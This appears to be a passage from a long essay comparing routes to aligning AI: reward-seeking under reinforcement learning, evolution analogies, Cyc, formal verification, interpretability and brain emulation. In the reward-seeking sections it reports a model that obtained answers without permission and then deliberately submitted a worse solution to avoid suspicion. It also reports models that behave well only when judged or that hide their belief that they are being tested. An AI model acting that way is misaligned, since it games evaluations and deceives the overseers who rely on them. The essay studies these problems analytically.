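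But the rise during training may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. With one positive case and one negative case, we can't tell whether the effect requires a more capable model, requires much more reinforcement learning, or came from something unusual about o3's training.

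Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* also raises a theoretical doubt, arguing that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems that aim at reward. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, so training cannot have strengthened the thought "this will get me reward" in a system that has never had it. Turner adds that if learning from reward always made people pursue reward, their brains could force them to become drug addicts. Yet many people avoid addictive drugs because they can see what would happen.

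This seems right about simple systems, such as the maze agents, which have no concept of being scored. It is less reassuring about models that reason about their graders, as some now do. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which a version of its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

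Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* takes a position in between. It treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would lead a model to score as well as possible in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain shortcut is acceptable. A model with good motives can then take the shortcut and also score well.

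### Why more varied training may not cure it

In the grain store, the obvious remedy was to cover more kinds of situation, which removes every rule that goes wrong in the new ones. But this cannot remove the rule "do what the grader rewards", because that rule never goes wrong in a situation that has a grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

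An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, and each round multiplies the strength of the habits that earned the reward by 1.1. A habit that suits one kind of task grows only when that task comes up, while the general habit of working out what the grader wants grows every round. Suppose also that the general habit starts out a million times weaker than each special one. With only one kind of task, both habits grow equally, so that gap remains. With ten equally common kinds, each special habit gets 20 rounds and becomes about 7 times stronger, while the general habit gets all 200 and becomes 190 million times stronger. The general habit ends up about 28 times as strong as each special one. It overtakes them by the end of training if there are about four or more kinds of task.

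*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in another toy model. Reward-seeking needed more variety to win when it was rarer at the start, but with enough variety it could win even if it was very rare at first.

These calculations compare reward-seeking with narrow habits. "Do what the makers intend" is also a general strategy, and it would gain from variety in the same way, at least where the grader rewards what the makers intend. The case for easier alignment is strongest when these two general strategies score about equally well, because much then depends on which was stronger before the rewards began.

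### Starting from the makers' own words

A language model is trained on so much human writing before it is trained with rewards that it can already use concepts such as honesty, promises and harm. Its makers therefore only have to get it to act on these concepts, which should be much easier than building them out of rewards.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour on a range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The good behaviour carried over to subjects outside the training, and the model became harder to corrupt with a hostile persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those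 models and that newer models had less room to improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe AI models as "grown, not crafted" on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training to the evolution of squirrels, which hoard nuts without knowing that winter is coming. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have understood what a winter was, so evolution kept a crude urge that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to do the same, taking whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They see an example in models that flatter their users, a habit that training rewarded because people liked it.

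The squirrel argument depends on the urge coming before the understanding, which squirrels never developed. A language model already understands a great deal before it is trained with rewards, so the search is not limited to crude urges. If early values tend to last, as they did in the mazes, this order might even protect the makers' concepts from later training.

The flattery example is a better argument than the squirrel example, because those models surely had some concept of helping people, and training still pushed them towards pleasing people instead. Having the right concept makes the right goal possible, but a model that has read human writing also knows about examiners, inspectors and tests, so the search can arrive at "find out what the grader wants" as well as "be honest".

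### What evolution did to humans

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison between AI training and human evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but it produced creatures who love sweet food, friendship and beauty. In the ancestral environment, sweetness was a good sign of nutrition. Once people could manufacture sweetness, it was no longer a reliable sign.

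Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this compares the wrong things. Evolution adjusted only the genome, which sets up a brain and its reward system, and each brain then learned during its own lifetime. People come to like ice cream because they are rewarded for eating it as they grow up, not because their minds were trained on the savannah and then moved to a new environment. Pope thinks a better comparison for AI training is the way a person's rewards shape that person's values, which he considers fairly closely connected.

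This weakens the analogy a good deal, because gradient descent works on the network directly, while evolution could not put the goal of reproducing directly into a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their point does not depend on the biological details, and that any method of growing a mind will have its own complications. That may be true, but a claim about any method needs evidence from outside biology. The eight rules in the grain store and the mazes provide some, but neither supports the stronger claim that the goals will almost certainly be strange and worthless.

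Others think evolution aligned humans rather well. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans are an outstanding success in evolutionary terms, because there are now more than eight billion of them. Most people also want sex and care about their children, which is close to what someone designing creatures to spread their genes would want.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the success came before people had much control over reproduction. Since reliable contraception arrived, people have kept the pleasure of sex while having fewer children, and birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half of all countries. Both sides describe the same history but disagree about when to judge the outcome. The later date matters more for alignment, because the worry is about what systems will do once they have new options. But it is still early, since fertility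 has been this low for only a couple of generations and evolution has had no time to respond. Makers who watch their systems could respond much faster.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich respond to writers who fear that competition among AI systems will amount to natural selection and give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argue that AI development looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility. Creatures that reproduce without supervision can be expected to be selfish, and Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that "went feral" in this way would be dangerous.

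They are probably right that AI systems need not be selfish, and a species that trains its machines under close control has no reason to expect them to behave like wolves. But breeders select animals by how docilely they *behave*. This works well with dogs, partly because a dog does not know it is being bred. The late version of o3 was more like a dog that behaves well when it is being judged. A system can also be misaligned without being selfish, as was the pneumonia program, which had no drives at all.

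### Which of this depends on humans

The arguments so far rest on very different requirements, and this decides how far they reach beyond Earth.

| Feature of training | What it requires | Which species would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules fit the same cases | A search that scores behaviour on limited cases | Every species that trains systems |
| Unscored traits grow along with the score | Repeated selection by score | Every species that trains systems |
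| Models learn to please the grader | Reinforcement learning, and models that can represent a grader | Probably many, once their systems are capable enough |
| Models flatter their makers | Scores based on the makers' approval | Species that enjoy flattery |
| Models have their makers' concepts before the rewards start | A huge record of the makers' writing or speech | Species that keep such records and train on them first |
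| Shape matters more than colour | A particular type of network | Species that use similar networks |

The top two rows show the basic difficulty, which arises at level 1, search using cheap computing. A species that had never heard of neural networks would still face it, because the same eight rules remain if programs are bred with a genetic algorithm. The difficulty matters most for opaque systems, since makers who could read a bad rule would discard it.

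The main advantage, however, is specific to level 4, because it comes from training on the makers' text before the rewards start. A species with few written records would have to train its systems from raw experience, so they would develop goals and understanding at the same time, much like the squirrel. Their makers might have to teach them concepts such as honesty through rewards alone. The human route may therefore be one of the easier versions of a hard route, and experience with language models could make alignment look easier than it would be for most species.

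The advantage of having plentiful text to train on also comes with a risk. Systems trained on text about graders will arrive at the strategy of pleasing them sooner. A species with little text might avoid this for a while, but it is unclear how long, because a capable system that learns from reward can presumably infer that something is giving the reward.

How hard these systems are to align probably also depends on the nature of their makers. *Reward Function Design* cites human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, and suggests that researchers should find out how those instincts work and try to copy the principle. Humans can study these instincts in themselves. A technological species descended from solitary hunters might have no such instincts to copy, and might write little about kindness for its systems to learn from.

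### Guesses about other species

Some people have nonetheless guessed how alignment goes for technological species in general, and the futurist John Smart is one of the optimists. He thinks intelligence develops in a partly predictable way, somewhat as an embryo does, and tends to become more ethical as it advances. The best support for this is human history, in which many societies have abolished slavery and become less violent. But humans are only one species, whose members had to live with others about as strong as themselves. Even if all evolved species tend to become more ethical, the systems they train might not. A system much more capable than its makers would not be under the same pressure, and it would have social instincts only if training had supplied them.

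Soares has made what he calls a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He admits he has little argument for it beyond a general sense that the problem is hard, but not that hard. The guess is compatible with very different views of how dangerous training is. If four fifths of species use training to build their first powerful minds and the other routes are safe, trained systems would have to go wrong about 42% of the time to produce Soares's figure. If only half of species use training, the required failure rate rises to about 67%.

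Soares is more pessimistic about humans than about the average alien. He suspects that a fair number of other species are cleverer, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans by the time they reach the human level of technology. A hive mind, for instance, would have no rivals to race against and could take as long as it liked. Nobody has observed such a species, so this is also a guess. But having more time could change the odds, because a species with centuries to spare would not have to rely on systems it could judge only by their behaviour.

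## Designing systems that can be understood

A species with enough time could spend centuries writing a mind by hand, so that someone could explain every part of it. Humans have tried this, and one team worked on it for about forty years.

### Three rules about a doorbell

A rule-based system holds facts and rules in a formal language, and a separate program, the inference engine, works out what follows from them. Suppose the system has three rules:

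1. If a person is eating, that person is awake.
2. If a person is awake and at home, that person can hear the doorbell.
3. If a person can hear the doorbell and it rings, that person knows someone is at the door.

Its makers add three facts: Mara is eating, Mara is at home, and the doorbell is ringing. The engine searches for a rule whose conditions all match facts it has. At first only rule 1 does, so the engine adds "Mara is awake". Now rule 2 matches, and the engine adds "Mara can hear the doorbell". Rule 3 then gives "Mara knows someone is at the door".

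Anyone can read the three steps that led to the conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, one of the rules or facts must be wrong, and a person can find and correct it.

If Mara puts on headphones, Rule 2 needs an exception. It needs others for deafness, a loud radio and a bell too faint to reach the garden. The exception for headphones needs its own exception, because they may be switched off. Twenty such circumstances, each of which may or may not hold, can combine in $2^{20}$ ways, or about a million. A few well-chosen rules can cover most of the combinations, but somebody has to think of all twenty circumstances first, and nothing in the system shows when one is missing.

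### Forty years of Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought the solution was to give programs enough common sense. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries but stalled once they had used up their initial rules of thumb. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. He expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading and doing its own experiments.

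Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his staff entered. Nobody eats while asleep. A person's nose is usually visible, while the heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such things out, because their authors can assume readers know them.

Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts Cyc's total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and reports that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. These figures imply $100,000 per person-year, which is reasonable, and 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes of working time. That is very fast for carefully considered rules, so many of the assertions were probably simple or entered in bulk. In 1986 Lenat had reportedly estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and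 probably twice that. Cyc took about as much labor as his higher estimate and ended up with at least 60 times as many assertions as he had thought necessary, but it still did not start learning by itself.

Cyc did have uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to give its chain of reasoning for each patient it picked. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it. Liu complains that Lenat's company was secretive and insular, and finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

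Size probably made things harder as well as better. Each new statement may combine badly with any of the earlier ones, and *n* statements form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. For 30 million statements that is about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$. If only one pair in a billion led to a false conclusion, there would be 450,000 errors to find. Cyc's staff reduced the problem by dividing the statements into separate contexts, so that what is true of vampires in novels would not affect medicine. But nobody who adds a rule to a system of that size can foresee everything that will follow from it. A system can therefore be readable in every part and still be hard to predict.

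Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, argued that whatever became of Cyc, somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason with it. Language models have since gone a long way towards this. They can answer questions about peanut butter and tables, even though nobody entered the answers by hand and hardly any text states them outright. The models learned the answers from the way people write about such things. This is another example of Sutton's bitter lesson, with the drawback that nobody can look up the rule a model uses.

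Cyc is still weak evidence that design cannot work. Its two thousand person-years of work is a tiny effort for a civilisation, since a million people could do as much in less than a day. Whether a bigger effort would succeed depends on how much of their knowledge people can write down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to lean stays upright by steering into a curve, and the curve has to satisfy

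$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g \tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where *r* is the radius of the curve, *θ* the angle of lean, *v* the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half the speed it is about 7. Cyclists get this right without knowing the formula, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride.

Cyclists cannot explain how they steer partly because the parts of the brain that produce speech have no access to the parts that keep balance. But even with perfect access, some skills might have no short explanation. Balancing has a short formula, which people found by studying bicycles rather than by introspection. Recognising a cow may have no such formula and depend instead on a very large number of connections that together give the right answer.

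Poor introspective access is probably common among evolved brains, because monitoring takes tissue and energy, and an animal gains little from being able to report how it keeps its balance. But access could vary a good deal between species. If a species had long depended on describing skills to its young, selection might have favoured individuals who could explain how they did things. Where a human expert says that an X-ray "just looks wrong", an expert of that species might list a hundred features and how much each one counted, and so its version of Cyc would have got further.

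Access would not help with knowledge that can't be stated briefly. A human brain has roughly $10^{14}$ connections. Someone who could sense the strength of each and dictate one per second would need about three million years. A million recorders working in parallel could finish in about three years, but they would produce a list of numbers as hard to understand as a trained network. The list would be a step towards copying a brain but would not help the species design one.

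Polanyi's point therefore probably applies to every evolved species to some extent. How much it limits a species depends on how much of its knowledge can be stated briefly, which nobody knows even for humans. Cammarata's preliminary finding that most neuron responses in one language model had a single main function is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that knowledge found by search may be tidier than it looks.

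### Proving what a system will not do

Engineers can sometimes guarantee one thing about a system without understanding all of it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this for AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system satisfies the specification.

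A reservoir makes a small example. In the world model, between 0 and 3 units of water flow in each hour, and a fully open gate lets out 5. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. The controller opens the gate fully whenever the level is above 90. The verifier has two cases to check:

- If the level is 90 or less, an hour's inflow can raise it to 93 at most.
- If the level is between 90 and 100, it gains at most 3 and loses 5, so it ends at 98 or less.

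A reservoir that starts at or below 100 will therefore never exceed 100. The proof covers every possible sequence of hours, which no amount of testing could do.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users still found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a tester intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is a little generous, because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the testers could claim only that it fails fewer than three times per million miles. The figure also applies only while conditions resemble those in the test, and they don't if the system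 can tell when it is being tested.

The reservoir proof requires only that the controller open the gate above 90. Below 90, a neural network could control the gate without anyone having to understand it. A system can therefore be guaranteed safe without being fully understood, as long as the proof covers everything that matters. The guarantee can also be weaker than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

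The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. The reservoir model fails if a storm brings 20 units in an hour, and the specification omits the village downstream, which the open gate may flood. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect relevant to safety and to err on the side of caution where possible. That is manageable for a reservoir but harder for a mind that talks to people all day, because it can affect almost anything. They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, but point to some proposals.

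### Two programmes in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. The programme's new director, Ammann, explains in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* that AI progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme will start with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

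Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because proofs have worked there before. An earlier American military programme used seL4, an operating system core that had been proved correct. seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has risen steeply as systems get larger, and Ammann hopes that AI agents will now do most of this work. A programme that set out to use proofs to contain powerful AI is now mainly building tools that powerful AI can use to prove things about other systems.

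Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a different attempt at the nonprofit LawZero. His proposed Scientist AI would still be a neural network trained on a huge amount of data. People would design its training so that it gives the network no reason to develop goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on two main measures.

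One measure is to label the data by source. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is safe, the network learns as a fact only that the newspaper reported it. It treats "the bridge is safe" as a hypothesis and estimates its probability from all the evidence. The network is then supposed to explain what people write and the goals they express, instead of imitating them. The other measure is never to reward the network for the effects of its answers, which removes the reinforcement learning that seems to have made o3 more attentive to its grader. Separate code would take any actions and withhold answers that the network itself judged too likely to cause harm.

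The safety argument ends in a bound:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly chosen networks with the same training error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If, for illustration, *R* were $10^{-12}$ and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion.

Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because they consider only harms that would require many coordinated false answers, which a random network would hardly ever produce. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training rewards dangerous behaviour. The first expectation is easier to accept, but rarity alone doesn't stop training from finding a network. Capable networks are also extremely rare among random ones, and training finds them because it rewards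 capability. The argument therefore depends on whether training for accurate prediction might indirectly favour dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues assume that it does so only by accident and within limits.

Much of the design is also unfinished. The step that labels the data has requirements but no finished algorithm yet. The network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, and Bengio and colleagues say they have not fully solved this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems built around the predictor. Some critics expect the system to arrive too late to matter because commercial AI is advancing so fast, a problem that a species under less pressure would not have.

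### Reading a network after training

Makers might also train an opaque system first and learn how it works afterwards. If they understood it well enough before it became dangerous, they would get most of the safety of designing a system while keeping the ease of search.

The most direct recent method translates a network's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first receives a list of numbers taken from inside the model under study and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal activity.

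Anthropic used this to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Observing behaviour misses such cases. But the training rewards reconstruction, not truthful or readable text, so a description could help the second copy while misleading a human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. The translator is also a trained network that nobody fully understands.

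Lindsey explains why such work has become urgent. Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and developers have relied on that text to catch bad intentions, but newer models have less need to write out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that should help within 18 months, and does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

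The tools are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat it as a preliminary result. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has a more ambitious plan, though so far it is a list of problems to solve. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to estimate how often a network would fail catastrophically from the structure it has learned, without seeing it fail. If a failure occurs once in a trillion inputs, testers would need about a trillion trials to expect to see one, whereas a good enough analysis of the mechanism might need none.

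Another option is to train networks to be readable from the start. Some image networks first identify named features, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then identify the bird from those features alone. This works where people can name the features, but as Polanyi observed, they often cannot. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all connections fixed at zero. They could then trace certain simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, to a handful of a model's parts. They estimate that such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability.

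Needing 100 to 1,000 times as much computing is prohibitive for human companies in competition, but it may not be for a patient species. That factor is about 7 to 10 doublings, so if computing doubles every two years, readable networks would lag behind ordinary ones by only 13 to 20 years. The larger doubt is whether the method still works for a network that can do research, since closing quotation marks is one of the simplest language tasks.

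### Seventeen million lines

Opaque systems can produce things that anyone can check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI, Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

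Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. If an earlier line establishes *P*, and another establishes "if *P* then *Q*", the checker accepts *Q*. It applies a few rules like this to each step in turn, so it can be a short program that people understand well. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. A person who read a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to read it.

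A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of these came with proofs that they could not accept a false one. The volunteers did not need to trust the author, and they ran the checks on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

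They also had to make sure that the code proved the right statement. In this case experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs several such tests before "checked in Lean" means much. In October OpenAI had released 722 papers of new mathematics, many of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's finding that of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but anyone who assumed so would have had a valid proof of something else, which is a clear example of the specification problem.

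Some mathematicians are unhappy with the new proofs for another reason. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that a proof should give people insight. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. These complaints show that people can know a result is correct and still be far from understanding it. They are not reasons to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

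Even someone who understood the 17 million lines might not understand the system that wrote them. A system that loves mathematics, one that wants a high score and one that is waiting for a chance to escape could all write the same lines, and the checker would accept them from any of the three. The check also works only where someone can state exactly what counts as success. No formal statement exists for "this is good advice", so the makers of a general mind still have to rely on the mind itself for most of what it does.

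### Designing a mind with opaque help

If AI can write a proof of that length, perhaps it could write a mind of that length in ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. Nobody has done this, but it may be the most likely way for humans to ever get a designed mind.

A species that used trained systems to design its first readable mind would not be designing from scratch, because it would already have built systems capable of this work by search and run the risks of doing so. A misaligned assistant could not get a false proof past a good checker, but it could suggest a specification with a gap in it. Ammann similarly says of ARIA's tools that as AI takes over the proofs, people have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions, and that how much help they can safely get still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

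If an AI wrote a mind in 17 million lines of code and nobody had read them, the result might not count as a designed system. The makers would know that it met the specification but not what each part did.

A cautious species might get around this by using narrow tools, perhaps for centuries, while it worked out a theory of minds. A program that only searches for proofs, for example, could be opaque without being a mind much more capable than its users, so design would still count as the species' first route. Humans did not stop at narrow tools. The systems that now prove theorems also write software and hold conversations, because the same training made them good at all of it.

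### A readable planner with the wrong goal

Suppose a species succeeds and writes a planner in which every line is clear. The planner lists the available plans, uses a world model to predict the result of each, scores the results against a written goal, and chooses the best. A district with 100 hungry people puts it in charge of food relief and gives it the goal of having as few people as possible on the hunger register at the end of the month.

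| Plan | On the register | Actually hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out the stored grain | 20 | 20 |
| Buy more grain and hand out all of it | 5 | 5 |
| Close the register and delete the names | 0 | 100 |

The planner chooses to delete the names even though its predictions are accurate, it has no hidden motive, and it pursues exactly the goal its makers wrote down. There was no training that another set of rules could have fitted equally well. Design has removed the goal-learning problem here, but not the specification problem.

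Readability does help the makers find their mistake. Before anything happens, they can read that the planner ranks the third plan highest because it leaves nobody on the register. They change the goal to "as few hungry people in the district as possible", and the planner's new plan is to drive the hungry people into the next district. They correct that as well. With a trained system, they might have learned about either error only from the results.

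This works because each plan fits on one line and its fault is obvious. A much more capable planner might recommend selling 40 tonnes of grain in the third week, based on prices in six towns and the likely reactions of several hundred traders. The makers could read all of that reasoning and still fail to see that the plan would lead to a famine two years later, especially if they had to approve a thousand such plans a day.

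The planner also needs a way to identify hungry people. Polanyi's point suggests that its makers may not be able to write down how to recognise a hungry person, in which case they will probably train a network on examples. Several rules will fit those examples, such as "is short of food" and "is thin", so the goal-learning problem returns in how the planner identifies hungry people. The makers could understand every line of the planner and still rely on a network they cannot interpret to decide who counts as hungry.

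## Copying a brain

Many people can recognise a hungry person, but nobody can write down how to do it. A species might copy the brain of someone with this skill, and the copy would have it too, even if no one could explain it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan to scan the tissue, turn the images into a software model, and run the model on a computer.

Under their main hypothesis, copying a brain requires only a complete list of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part responds to the signals it receives. The copyists don't need a theory of how thinking works. Similarly, people can get an old video game to run on a new computer by reproducing what each chip in the original machine did, even if they don't know how the game's programmers wrote it.

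An emulation in this sense has to go through the same inner steps as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A true emulation would either remember or say it could not.

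### What can go wrong at each step

Current methods of scanning at this level of detail need a dead brain in slices a few tens of nanometres thick. After photographing the slices, usually with an electron microscope, technicians have to follow every nerve fibre from one image to the next, and the thinnest are only about 50 nanometres across. If the chance of losing a fibre is *p* at each image, the chance of following it through *n* images is

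$$(1-p)^n$$

A fibre 1 millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If tracing makes one error per million images, the chance of following the fibre to the end is 95%. A fibre 10 centimetres long crosses five million slices, and the chance of following it to the end is below 1%. A large brain therefore needs more tracing, and the tracing must be more accurate.

A brain also takes a long time to photograph. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to photograph a mouse brain, by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so a thousand of these microscopes would need about 190 years.

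The second step is to work out how the tissue behaved when it was alive. Electron microscope images show which neurons connect but reveal little about the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can fill in some of this from recordings of living brains, but many settings of a model can reproduce the same recordings, much as eight rules fitted the same training in the grain store. Switching individual neurons on and off rules out more of the wrong settings than watching alone. But nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time.

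Running the model depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that copyists can ignore everything below some level of detail. An engineer can copy a computer chip's logic without tracking its electrons, but turbulent water has no such level, and if brains are like turbulent water, emulation will not work. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected the right level to lie somewhere between networks of firing neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside each cell. Because brains are noisy, the copy would only have to do things that the original might have done, rather than match it impulse for impulse.

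Memory and communication between chips are probably bigger obstacles than the amount of arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second. At that rate, simulating all 86 billion neurons in a human brain for a year would take about $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. The computation that trained GPT-6 Astra could have run this simulation for roughly 90 to 1,200 years. But one simplified simulation with 86 billion neurons used 14,012 graphics chips and still took one to two minutes to produce each second of activity. Its makers had estimated its wiring from coarse brain scans, so it did not copy any particular person's brain.

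### Wiring maps and working copies

A wiring map, or connectome, lists the neurons in a piece of tissue and the connections between them. The first step and part of the second produce roughly such a map, but a working copy of a brain needs much more. Most of the progress so far has been in making these maps.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | 136 neurons, one style of crawling |
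| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete since 2024 | Whole brain, highly simplified |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Full size, but with estimated wiring |

The worm C. elegans is the clearest example of the difference between mapping a brain and copying it. Researchers took 15 years to trace its 302 neurons by hand, and four decades after they published the map, nobody has built a working copy. One reason is that the map leaves out some of the signals. When another team stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the effect across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. Up to half of the connections can also vary between worms, even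 genetically identical ones.

The fly map of 2024 covers more than 50 million connections. It took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model with a single adjustable number, which sets how strongly every connection acts. When they compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, mostly on feeding and grooming, 91% were right. Such accuracy from so simple a model suggests that wiring alone explains a lot of a fly's behaviour. But the model leaves out most chemical signalling, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

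In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model fly brain controlling a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company described it as a complete emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, but Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. The company had used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body, and the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected this way might walk. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, largely agreed that it was not a full copy. One test would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the fly walks worse.

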